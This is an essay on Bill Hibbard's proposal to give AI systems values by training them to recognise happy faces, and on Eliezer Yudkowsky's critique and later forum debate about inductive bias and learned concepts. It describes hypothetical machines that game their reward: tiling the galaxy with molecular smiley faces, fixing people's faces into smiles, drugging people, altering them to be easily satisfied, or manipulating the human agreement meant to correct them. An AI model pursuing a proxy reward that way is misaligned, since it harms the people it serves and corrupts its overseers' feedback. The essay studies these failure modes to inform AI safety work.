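# Teaching AI the concept of happiness: why examples of smiling people may produce the wrong concept

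## The proposal to teach a simple machine to recognise happiness first

People use the concept of happiness every day but have never defined it exactly. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure and others with satisfaction with one's life, but none of their definitions is precise enough to turn into computer code. This makes it hard for engineers to give the concept to a machine that is meant to act for people's good.

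One answer is to use examples. Parents teach the word "dog" by pointing at dogs, and most children soon apply it correctly to dogs they have never seen before. An engineer can similarly try "pointing at a concept", which means giving a machine examples of happiness instead of a definition. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed teaching machines about happiness this way. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happy people by their faces, voices and body language, and what they learned would become the built-in values of machines much more intelligent than any human. Hibbard revised the plan over the next few years and disowned it in 2012. It is still worth studying because he described it plainly enough to reveal the assumptions behind teaching by example.

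### How a smile detector works

Suppose an engineer wants a program that tells smiling faces from other faces. She collects a few thousand photographs and pays people, called labellers, to mark each one "smile" or "no smile". The marked photographs are the training examples. The program is a classifier, which means it learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. During training, it guesses a label for each photograph, and a procedure adjusts its internal settings slightly whenever the guess differs from the label. After many rounds, its guesses match nearly all the labels, although nobody has given it a definition of a smile.

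The engineer wants the program to classify photographs that the labellers never saw, but the labelled examples alone cannot determine how it will do so. Five new photographs can be sorted into smiles and non-smiles in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the existing labels are consistent with all of them. Two programs, one that had learned "the corners of the mouth turn up" and another that had learned "the teeth show", might agree on every training photograph but disagree about a closed-mouth smile. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. This bias comes from the design of the program and the training procedure (many learners favour simple rules, for instance), and every learner needs some, because without it a program would have no basis for classifying a new photograph. In *Magical Categories*, an essay against Hibbard's plan, Eliezer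 Yudkowsky (2008) calls learning from labelled examples "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

The new photographs may also differ in kind from those the detector was trained on, which is called distribution shift. If the training set shows only healthy adults facing the camera, and a hospital then installs the detector on its wards, the new images will include babies, patients with facial paralysis and cartoon faces on the walls of the children's unit. High accuracy before the shift is no statistical guarantee of accuracy after it.

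An engineer who wants to detect happiness cannot photograph it directly, but she can photograph smiles and use them as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what she cares about. Even if the detector identifies smiles perfectly, it may still be wrong about who is happy.

So far the program only sorts pictures, but it can affect behaviour once someone connects it to a second system that acts. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning on which Hibbard built his plan, a system tries out behaviours and receives a number, the reward, which training makes it tend to increase. If the system controls a companion robot and the smile detector supplies the reward, one point for every smile it finds, the robot tries jokes, music and silence, and comes to do more of whatever tended to precede smiles, without its designers having to specify how to cheer anyone up.

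### The plan of 2001

Hibbard (2001) set out the proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. He expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines much more intelligent than people shortly after that. Such a machine would hold conversations with billions of people at once, and people would understand its mind about as well as pets understand their owners'. He asked what could make it safe to live with, and answered that it needed emotions, in a rather technical sense of the word. Every learner needs values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. Animals have values for eating, reproducing and avoiding pain, and in humans these values are called emotions. He wrote that the machine's primary emotion should be unconditional love for all humans, by which he meant wanting people to be happy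 and to prosper.

In the proposal, relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire what these machines have learned into more complex, intelligent machines as their innate values. The recognition of happiness stays fixed from then on and determines the reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The intelligent machine works out its own behaviour based on this reward.

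Hibbard wanted the machine to respond to more than the faces in front of it. Investors already used learning programs to predict securities prices, and he thought intelligent machines could likewise learn to predict future human happiness. These predictions could themselves serve as values, as could predictions of health and wealth. Such a machine could recommend a painful operation because the expected years of good health afterwards would count in the operation's favour.

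He also warned that a machine whose only goal was to raise average happiness might find that the deaths of unhappy people raised the average. (If one person scores +2 and another −2, the average is 0, and it becomes 2 when the unhappy person dies.) He instead modelled the goal on a mother's love for her children, since she values each child and puts her energy where the need is greatest. He thought it dangerous to make machines want human company, because people sometimes wish to be alone, and suggested rewarding machines when people want their company. He also ruled out any value in the machine's own interest, because nobody would be able to follow its thinking well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and ours.

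### Why learned values, and why so early

Hibbard developed the plan as an alternative to laws such as the Laws of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov formulated in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders that do not conflict with this, and must protect itself unless either duty forbids it. Hibbard objected that laws are always ambiguous and need judges to apply them. He compared them to expert systems, programs that try to produce intelligence from hand-written rules, and thought that both failed for the same reason. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed shaping the machine's motives instead, so that it would aim at safe behaviour of its own accord. Reinforcement learning suited this plan because, as Hibbard (2006) put it in *Reply to AIRisk*, it separates an AI's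 motives from its means of achieving them. The designer can therefore settle the motives without knowing which learning algorithm will eventually make the machine intelligent.

Hibbard makes the case for learning values rather than writing them down most clearly in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which researched the safety of advanced AI. Hibbard pointed out that linguists spent generations formulating the rules of language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly. Programs that extracted statistical patterns from large amounts of actual speech and writing did better. He concluded that people cannot write down rules that accurately model their own behaviour, including rules for what they value. For example, a person labelling photographs can mark a face as happy without being able to explain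 why.

Hibbard's column does not argue separately for starting with simple machines, but two of its premises support doing so. First, values guide learning, so an intelligent machine needs them before it learns how to behave. If its designer waits, the machine will already have been learning in the service of something else. Second, if people cannot follow the thoughts of a highly intelligent machine, they should settle its values while they can still see what they are doing. A face recogniser is a low-powered system, one well below human ability overall and therefore still safe to train and correct. When it mistakes a grimace for a smile, the engineers can add grimaces to the training set and start again.

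### Recognition that keeps learning

Critics attacked the plan within two years. Yudkowsky, the best known of them, objected that drugs or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy a machine trained on expressions of happiness. Hibbard answered that this describes a reflex and has nothing to do with intelligence. In the email *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) compared the machine to a baby, who loves its mother at first for touch, warmth, milk and smiles. As the baby's mind grows, it connects these simple values to a detailed picture of the mother and her surroundings. He expected an intelligent machine to do the same and come to equate human happiness with family life, adequate food and shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work. The smiles of the first stage would therefore be only a starting point, and most of the content of "happiness" would come from the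 intelligent machine's own model of the world.

A year later, Hibbard changed the design in a 2004 symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*. He granted that training on labelled examples could produce fixed abilities to recognise humans and their happiness, but he judged it safer to let the machine keep learning to recognise them, because the world changes and intelligent machines would change it further. The new design has two interacting parts, here called the recogniser and the actor. The recogniser learns to identify humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises as human agree with it. The actor learns how to behave in the world, and is rewarded for human happiness as judged by the recogniser's current criteria.

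The recogniser might, for example, classify a quiet man at a party as unhappy. If he and his friends say that he is enjoying himself, the recogniser receives a poor reward and adjusts its criteria. The actor, which had been trying to draw him into conversation, then gains nothing by doing so and stops. Hibbard thought that people work in much the same way, since they respond to other people's expressions and keep relearning how to read them. Developers now train language models using reward models that predict human approval, which involves a comparable division between judging and acting. Yudkowsky (2012) recorded the revision in a footnote in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, although he had told Hibbard that he saw no important difference between the two versions.

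The 2004 paper also says more about time. A reinforcement learner typically adds up the rewards it expects, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose a drug gives a reward of +1 at once and −0.2 at each of the next ten steps. With γ = 0.5 the total is about +0.80, and the machine learns to hand out the drug. With γ = 0.99 the total is about −0.89, and it learns not to. Hibbard wanted powerful machines to weight the long term heavily for this reason. He also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness, so that machines would attend to the people who need help. He proposed keeping the dead in the calculation at the worst possible score. If that score is −10, the death of the unhappy person in the earlier two-person example lowers the average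 from 0 to −4.

These details, he added, are really political questions for an informed public to settle.

*The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) also changed the target, choosing long-term life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life, over immediate pleasure. Hibbard considered a complex formula for human well-being but rejected it because he thought letting each person express their own well-being showed more respect for human freedom. To balance one person against another, he borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people ignorant of their own place in society would want to help the worst off most. He concluded that machines should try to raise the happiness of the least happy, but recognised that a few inconsolable people could then take up all the machines' effort.

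In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) repudiated part of his original plan, the claim that recognition of humans and their emotions should be hard-wired. His own worry was that a machine with fixed criteria might discover that people would be happier in some other physical form, and then modify itself, or build a replacement, so as to go on recognising them as human. If that was likely, he reasoned, designers might as well build in continued learning from the start. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence on the 2001 design, but he still held that a superintelligence's basic value should be collective long-term human happiness.

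### What became of the plan

In September 2012, Hibbard gave up this goal too, or at least his method of pursuing it. In a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged a mistake common to his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008. A machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction will maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. Continued relearning does not prevent this, because the altered people really are satisfied and would presumably tell the recogniser so. Hibbard declared the old idea superseded by his conference paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), which proposes a two-stage design for powerful AI that begins with learning a model of the environment.

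The later designs replace the reward signal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and define it on the machine's own model of the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) used himself as an example of the difference. He does not take up methamphetamine, however strong the pleasure, because his model of the world includes what addiction would do to his health and marriage, and he cares about those now. He conceded that the approach needs an accurate model, since a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will come to harm whatever his values are.

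Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a more specific remedy for the problem of altered people, a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If a machine has changed everyone by 2050 so that they are delighted with very little, the people of 2050 will rate the result highly. The people of 2030 might be appalled, and this design could use their judgement instead.

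In 2012 Hibbard still believed that people cannot describe their values in rules and that machines should learn them statistically. But he was now writing about human values in general rather than happiness, and he rejected maximising pleasure as a summary of them. The order of work changed most. His 2001 plan was for simple machines to learn the concept of happiness first. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, he said that once people know how to build intelligent machines, they can apply those machines to learning human values, and that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn them. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn human values is different from being motivated to serve them. Hibbard said that he had no proof of a solution and attributed their disagreement to different intuitions.

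Hibbard has not gone back to the earlier scheme. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), he welcomed a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell as a vindication of his 2012 paper. By then he was mainly concerned with a different danger. He had told Muehlhauser that he was less afraid of a machine ignorant of human values than of one that knew its wealthy owners' values and dominated everyone else on their behalf. The later writings listed on his page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* are mostly about transparency, regulation and propaganda.

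### Four assumptions

The plan to start by teaching a simple machine to recognise happiness depends on four assumptions. Any one of them could be false even if the other three were true.

The proposal works only if faces, voices and body language carry enough information about how people feel for a machine to learn from them, and if the errors are not all in the same direction. The 2005 version places this requirement on people's expressions of satisfaction with their lives, over years rather than moments.

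**A limited learner can extract the concept.** A machine well below human ability has to learn, from a finite set of examples, a rule that sorts new cases as people would, including cases unlike any in its training. This requires a suitable inductive bias. The 2004 revision eases the requirement somewhat, because people can keep correcting the recogniser. Hibbard's 2012 position drops the assumption that the learner is limited.

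**People have a shared concept of happiness for the machine to learn.** When labellers mark a face as happy, or agree with a machine's classification, they must be applying a reasonably stable concept that they share. Hibbard relied on this in 2006, when he argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify within the range of general human consensus. He allowed for borderline cases and minor disagreements. In 2012 he listed larger difficulties with human values as a whole: people's preferences are often inconsistent, change with experience, and differ from person to person.

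The proposal assumes that a recogniser that works well while only observing people will still work well when a far more capable machine tries to raise its score. That machine can create situations that no labeller has ever seen, and it can change the people whose happiness it is supposed to serve. In 2012, Hibbard acknowledged an error concerning this assumption.

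## The case that examples of smiles leave the concept of happiness open

A photograph of a laughing woman is an example of a happy person, but also of a face, an open mouth, and a picture that a labeller would call happy. Between 2003 and 2008, Yudkowsky argued that labelled examples leave open which of these concepts a machine will learn, and that learning the wrong one could be fatal once the machine was powerful. Most of his argument concerns the assumption that a limited learner can extract the concept of happiness, but part of it applies even to a machine that has learned exactly the concept its trainers labelled.

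### How the dispute began

Hibbard and Yudkowsky first argued about regulation. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) accused the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, of overlooking the importance of politics in making AI safe. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation in enough detail for a government to enforce it. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, which he guessed at 10¹⁵ operations per second, should start with human happiness as its only value. Experts in human behaviour would train the system that recognises happiness. Hibbard had written three days earlier that existing or near-future machine learning could do this.

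Yudkowsky replied with his objection about drugs and tiny mannequins. He added that the regulation would appear to work as long as the machine could not physically replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. A weak machine could therefore pass every test without giving engineers any reason to trust a stronger one.

Besides comparing the machine to a baby, Hibbard complained that the same objection would work against any values defined by things a machine can observe. He wanted values of that kind because he thought a word like "altruism" means nothing to a machine until it has connected the word with experience, and it needs values before then. He concluded that its earliest values have to be something a simple system can already detect. It is fair to demand this of any rival plan, but that does not show that what a simple system can detect is close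 enough to happiness.

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his book chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). In it he quotes the 2001 plan and asks whether a powerful machine built that way would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. A machine that earns a point for every smile gets the most points by making each smile from as little material as possible. Hibbard protested, and the two exchanged long emails that June. Yudkowsky developed his side of the argument two years later in *Magical Categories*.

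### Counting the concepts

The essay includes a count of the concepts a learner has to choose between. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is either black or white, so there are 2^65536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. Here, a concept is any way of sorting all possible images into "smile" and "not smile". Each image can go into either group, so there are 2^(2^65536) concepts.

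Each newly labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After a million labels, 2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000) concepts still fit, and a million is negligible compared with 2^65536. A learner with no preference among concepts would need a label for every possible image to narrow them down to one, which would leave no new images to classify.

The same is true in a much smaller case. Suppose things differ only in whether they have a smiling shape, whether they are a living person, and whether they are pleased inside. These three yes-or-no properties give 2³ = 8 kinds of thing, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those kinds into happy and not happy. The engineer labels two of the eight kinds.

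| Example | Smiling shape | Living person | Pleased inside | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend laughing at a party | yes | yes | yes | happy |
| A waiter smiling politely on a bad day | yes | yes | no | none |
| A smiling robot, if robots could be pleased | yes | no | yes | none |
| A tiny moulded smiley face | yes | no | no | none |
| A woman absorbed in a good novel | no | yes | yes | none |
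| A man crying at a funeral | no | yes | no | not happy |
| A faceless machine, if machines could be pleased | no | no | yes | none |
| A stone | no | no | no | none |

Six kinds have no label, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the engineer's examples. The moulded smiley face counts as happy in 32 of them. If she labels the waiter "not happy", 32 concepts remain, and 16 of them include the moulded face. Even if she also labels the novel reader, the robots and the stone, half of the remaining concepts will include the moulded face until she labels the face itself.

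The count treats every concept as equally likely, but a real learner prefers some concepts to others, so its chance of getting the moulded face wrong need not be even. For example, a program that considers only rules about a single feature would find two that fit the original pair of labels, "has a smiling shape" and "is pleased inside". The waiter's label rules out the first, and the second excludes the moulded face. The program's inductive bias therefore lets it classify the face correctly from three examples.

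That program had an advantage over one working from photographs, because a camera does not record whether the waiter is pleased. Suppose the photograph program can detect only whether something has a smiling shape and whether it is a living person. "Has a smiling shape" still fits the first two labels, and so does "is a living person with a smiling shape". A learner that prefers shorter rules will choose the first, which also covers the moulded face. Preferring shorter rules is often sensible, but here it leads to the wrong rule.

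### Smiley faces and tanks

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine trained on images of three smiles, labelled positive, and of several frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The machine then becomes superintelligent and is given eleven new images, including one ordinary smile, more frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories (factories that build things molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces. People would want it to pick out only the ordinary smile, but if it also picked out the two smiley faces, its choices would still fit every label it received.

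An earlier version, which Yudkowsky emailed to Hibbard in June 2006, has dogs in place of the frowns. With only animals and vehicles as negative examples, the machine could have learned "human face" instead of "smile". Adding frowns rules out this mistake but not the smiley faces.

An engineer could fix this particular case by adding pictures of smiley faces labelled "not a smile", but Yudkowsky answers that people have not thought of most of the borderline cases a powerful machine could create. He gives another example, a tiny artificial agent whose happiness counter reads an astronomically large number. Trainers also cannot wait for such cases to turn up. As he told Hibbard, a young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, its makers' frowns would count for very little in its reward compared with all the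 smiley faces.

He also tells a story about the US Army, in which researchers wanted a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, to find camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest, all of which it classified correctly. The Pentagon then tested the network on its own photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

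Yudkowsky says he never found an original source for this story and that it may not be true, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. But it illustrates why a standard precaution can fail. The researchers sensibly kept back some photographs for testing, but these came from the same outings as the training set and so had the same link between tanks and clouds. Such a test only checks performance on situations like those in training, and a superintelligent machine would face different ones.

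In his email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky also reversed the story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, but a slightly different learning program had produced a tank detector from the same photographs and labels, they would have thought the network stupid for missing the obvious difference between sun and cloud. Both networks would have classified the photographs they were given correctly. Whether the result looks stupid depends on what the researchers wanted, which the photographs don't show.

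### Categories that depend on values

The argument so far applies to any concept, including "tank". Yudkowsky thinks that concepts such as happiness have a further difficulty because they are what he calls unnatural categories, whose boundaries depend sensitively on the values of the person drawing them. An atom with 26 protons is iron regardless of what anyone wants it for, but whether a painted smile counts as a smile depends on why someone is asking. A person sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, while a person deciding what a superintelligent machine should produce would not want it to count painted smiles.

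The most serious example in *Magical Categories* is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece might learn to tell them apart perfectly, but according to the essay, it could not learn from them whether ending Schiavo's life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was kept on life support after losing much of their brain, so the people labelling the pictures would never have had to think about such a case, and their moral views about it could not have affected any label.

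The same problem arises with happiness. Labelled photographs of weddings and funerals do not settle whether someone on a permanent, harmless drug high is happy in the sense we want machines to promote. To answer this, people have to decide what they value about happiness, which they may never have had to do before. A machine could still give the answer they would reach, but it would need information beyond the photographs, such as from its design or other data about people.

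In the essay, Yudkowsky attributes two mistakes to Hibbard. The first is underestimating how complicated a familiar concept is. People judge new cases without noticing the many considerations behind their judgement, so they think a few examples convey them all. The second, which Yudkowsky calls anthropomorphic optimism, is expecting a machine to rule out the same plans people do, although it may be searching by a different standard. People imagining how to make the world happier search for plans they would like, so they never consider covering the galaxy with smiley faces. Yudkowsky uses "magical category" for a simple word, such as "happy", that a designer expects to convey all these considerations by itself.

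The argument about values is more convincing for drugs than for smiley faces. People could adopt a rule that happiness requires a living person without difficult moral reasoning, and it would exclude the moulded face, but no equally easy rule settles the case of the drug. One reader commenting on the essay similarly called the smiley faces far less plausible than the story about tanks, and suggested that Yudkowsky should have imagined a machine that made everyone deeply content by putting a drug in the water supply.

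### Learning "smile" correctly and then making smiles

Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if the machine classifies every human facial expression exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so everything seems to be going well. Once it has advanced technology, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. The machine has learned perfectly what a smile is, but its designers were using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

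More varied photographs or a learner with a better inductive bias might prevent the machine from counting smiley faces as smiles. Neither would stop it from manufacturing real smiles, because that failure comes from what the engineers chose to reward. The two failures need different remedies, although they can look alike to an observer. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a machine that learns from examples of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, which seems to confirm that the method works, but later it covers the universe with molecular smiley faces. This short account does not distinguish a machine that misunderstood "smile" from one that understood it and found an easy way to make more smiles.

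In Hibbard's 2001 design, the built-in recogniser determines the reward. Hibbard could object that he had always wanted machines to value happiness, and to treat smiles only as evidence of it. By his account, the machine would learn a rich model of human life, which would show that a permanently fixed face does not belong to a happy person. But even if that model represents the person as miserable, the machine's behaviour will not change unless the recogniser takes this into account.

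### Whether a capable machine would be so stupid

Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario was absurd. He wrote in June 2006 that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would not fail at "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". In his public reply to the chapter, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a person.

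Yudkowsky answered that telling things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can tell a photograph of a tank from a photograph of a forest by checking whether the pixels match, but this check does not determine which photograph belongs in the positive group. A superintelligence would notice the differences between a molecular smiley face and a smiling woman, but it could still put them in the same category, as people do with a poodle and a Great Dane.

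He also objected to the idea that the machine would look at its own goal and see that its makers had meant something else. "The AI is the code", he told Hibbard, so it does not receive the code from its programmers to check and return if there is a mistake. If a rule in the code is mistaken, the machine judges everything by that mistaken rule. He told Hibbard that greater size would not help either, because a neural network as big as a planet, given the same photographs, would have confused tanks with the weather in the same way.

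Hibbard replied that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He pointed out that human brains are also networks and achieve intelligence "in an easily portable size". More importantly, he expected a capable machine to learn the human consensus about how to classify things, and he saw no disagreement among people about whether a molecular smiley face is a human being.

This reply relies on the revised design of 2004, in which people's agreement trains the recogniser. Yudkowsky thought the revision only moved the problem. Instead of tiny faces, he imagined tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!", which the machine would count as people agreeing with it. In *Magical Categories*, he pictured the machine mass-producing things that resembled programmers by its own standards and that called hydrogen atoms happy. Before people's agreement can correct the machine's concept of happiness,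 the machine needs concepts of agreement and of people, which it also has to learn from examples.

I think Hibbard's position is somewhat stronger than Yudkowsky allowed. In the 2004 design, only those whom the machine already recognises as human can vote, so a chirping loudspeaker counts only if the machine mistakes it for a person. Schiavo's case shows that "human" has difficult borderline cases, but a loudspeaker is not one of them. If "human" is easier to learn than "happy", the design uses an easier concept to teach a harder one. The machine could still obtain real people's agreement by manipulating them, which is close to the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012.

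Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to test his argument against a stronger scenario, in which the machine recognises people's emotions as accurately as any human, keeps relearning how to do so, and models what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed these details as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". He also objected to the word "recognises", which suggests that happiness is there in the data to be found. He preferred to say that the machine classifies as humans do, and Hibbard accepted the change. They now agreed on the standard the machine had to meet. But Hibbard's scenario assumed that the machine already met it, and Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to make a machine do so.

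Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a related objection in the comments on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that maximising happy faces was too shallow a goal to give a machine. But he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, concepts that capture what matters across many cases. In his view, a superintelligent machine might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had failed to distinguish happy faces from happy people.

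Yudkowsky repeated that the issue was classification. The smile of someone with a badly burned face is also unusual, he said, and recognising this does not settle whether a machine should count it. He also doubted that each thing has a single deep abstraction to find. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and a good that people buy and sell, and each description is useful for something. He added that Legg's point could even count against Hibbard's plan, because a machine that is rewarded for smiles and never confuses them with happiness will go on pursuing smiles.

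Legg's argument gives a reason to think that a superintelligent machine would be less likely to misunderstand people, but it does not settle whether the machine would care about what it understood. The argument also does little to support Hibbard's original plan, because a machine far below human ability may have only shallow abstractions to pass on to its successors.

### How much of this is logic

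Parts of Yudkowsky's argument apply to any learner. Labels for some cases do not determine the labels for the rest, the ability to tell two things apart does not show whether they belong in the same category, and success on one kind of case does not guarantee success on another. These points do not depend on how the learner works, so Hibbard's complaints about old neural networks do not affect them.

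But a concept that excludes smiley faces fits the labels as well as one that includes them, so logic alone does not show which one a machine will learn. That depends on the machine's inductive bias, and so does the claim about the planet-sized network. More computing power adds no information to 100 photographs, but a larger network trained differently may learn a different concept from them. Engineers would have to run the experiment to find out. Yudkowsky described the general problem as solvable, though not with small patches.

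The argument from the number of possible images also applies to every other concept that anyone has learned. If it showed that examples cannot teach happiness, it would also show that they cannot teach a child the word "dog". Anyone who thinks happiness is especially hard to teach therefore needs a reason specific to happiness. Yudkowsky's reason is that the concept's boundary depends on human values, which does not follow from the number of possible images.

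### Why happiness might be harder than "car"

In 2022, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that low-powered systems have great difficulty learning high-level human concepts such as happiness. He expected a low-powered system shown examples of smiling people to learn a badly distorted version of the concept. He distinguished this from the worry that machines will understand people's wishes only when people can no longer control them, and from the worry that nobody knows how to make a machine pursue a concept it does understand.

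Habryka expected machines to learn robust versions of some human concepts, such as "car", and thought that the Yudkowsky of 2008 would have agreed. He put "happiness" in a different group, with "goodness" and "low impact" (not changing the world very much). He thought these concepts depend on the whole way humans divide up and think about the world, so a learner has to understand much of that to model them accurately. He also thought people were too optimistic that other kinds of mind would arrive at the same concepts by themselves.

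Cars have many features in common, regardless of what people think of them. They weigh a tonne or more, carry people along roads and need fuel or electricity. A machine that had to predict traffic, accidents or petrol sales would do better if it grouped cars together, even if its designers had never mentioned them. Learning any of these tasks could therefore lead it to form roughly the same concept of a car that people have.

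Suppose a woman is cheerful every day because she does not know that her husband has gambled away their savings. She is happy if happiness is a pleasant state of mind, but not if it requires her life to be going well. A machine could measure her smile, her voice and even her brain activity without determining which meaning its designers intended. It would also need information about why people care about happiness, and whether they would still want the kind that depends on being deceived. A simple system trained on faces has none of this information, and "smiling" or "looks cheerful" would fit its examples.

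The difference between cars and happiness is one of degree, since cars have borderline cases too. A machine rewarded for the number of cars might fill warehouses with toy ones. Requiring that a car be able to carry a person along a road would exclude the toys, and most people would accept that test without debating their values. It is much harder to think of a test that separates the happiness people want from every substitute a machine could produce.

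Habryka had much weaker evidence that existing systems had failed to learn the concept. He said that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave incoherent answers to questions about happiness, and he thought that humans also lacked a coherent model of it. He did not report a systematic test. Moreover, GPT-3 learned from text, so its answers are weak evidence about what a simple system would learn from pictures of smiling people.

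## The case that modern machine learning weakens the old objection

Habryka made these claims while arguing with Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong about neuroscience and machine learning. Cannell thought that progress in deep learning since 2008 had weakened Yudkowsky's case against Hibbard. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers on very large amounts of data. These networks can recognise things that nobody knows how to define, and Cannell thought they might also learn a reasonable approximation of what people want.

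Someone who takes this view can accept the arithmetic in *Magical Categories*, because the learner's inductive bias still determines which concept it learns. In 2008 nobody knew how helpful the biases of a very large neural network would be. Engineers have since trained many such networks, which have learned human-like concepts far more often than one would expect from the number of alternative concepts.

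### Two ways for a machine to learn about happiness

Habryka first told Cannell that nobody had doubted that a superintelligent AI would learn what people value, and that the difficulty was getting it to care. Cannell replied that Habryka was confusing two kinds of learning. A superintelligent machine will learn about human happiness as it learns about everything else. But Hibbard's recogniser has to learn about happiness earlier, while machines are still weak. What the stronger machine learns later comes too late to help, because it already has its goal.

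Yudkowsky predicted that Hibbard's machine would end up maximising smiles. Cannell took this to mean that the training would produce the wrong concept. Experience with training can count against that prediction, but not against Yudkowsky's other objection, that a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would manufacture real ones. Cannell called the criticism overconfident, but he was not optimistic about Hibbard's 2001 plan either. He preferred to work out how the human brain acquires its values, or to have machines maximise people's empowerment, their ability to do whatever they turn out to want. He thought empowerment was simpler to specify than happiness.

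Zack Davis, another writer on LessWrong, quoted passages from *Magical Categories* that better support Cannell's reading. In them, Yudkowsky says the real problem is communication, because no training data can fully mark out the boundaries of a category like "good". Davis argued that, on this account, the machine fails to care about goodness because it never learned what goodness is. If labelled data can teach a much better approximation of goodness than seemed possible in 2008, this danger is smaller. Davis still thought humanity might die, but for somewhat different reasons. Habryka agreed that these quotations were better, and suggested that between 2008 and 2013 Yudkowsky's circle might have shifted its emphasis from whether a machine would know what is good to whether it would care.

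### Chess, and networks that should have memorised

Davis also pointed out that one of the essay's examples was out of date. To illustrate a naive hope, Yudkowsky imagines someone building a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. He says people in the 1950s wrongly thought AI might be that simple. But DeepMind's AlphaZero program learns chess in roughly this way. It plays against itself many times, and training adjusts its network to predict who will win from each position and which moves are worth considering.

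Habryka objected that DeepMind's game programs also search through possible continuations before they move, so their strength does not come from the network alone. Another participant replied by citing DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo, an earlier program for the board game Go. One of its networks, choosing moves without search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ranked as a good amateur and ran 100,000 simulations per move. This result shows that a trained network can learn much of what people once thought required search. It does not show how much the network could have learned from examples of human play alone, because it had already improved by playing against itself.

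But the chess example applies less well to happiness. The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a computer can produce millions of games and label every one correctly. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, made this point about Go in 2023 while arguing that other skills would not improve as suddenly. No rule determines whether an imagined life is happy, so a computer has to rely on people's labels, which can be wrong.

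Pope, who put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 5%, was replying to an interview in which Yudkowsky called it almost certain. He recalled that experts in learning theory once expected very large networks to fail, because a network with tens of millions of adjustable settings can memorise the label of every photograph in a smaller training set, which would not help it classify new photographs. In practice, ordinary training usually produces networks that classify new photographs well, even though there are vastly more ways to memorise a training set than to learn something useful from it. This is direct evidence against treating all the concepts that fit the labels as equally likely.

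Pope described another experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million settings by varying only 40 quantities. He concluded that training explores a tiny part of the space of possible networks, so the size of the full space is a poor guide to what training will produce.

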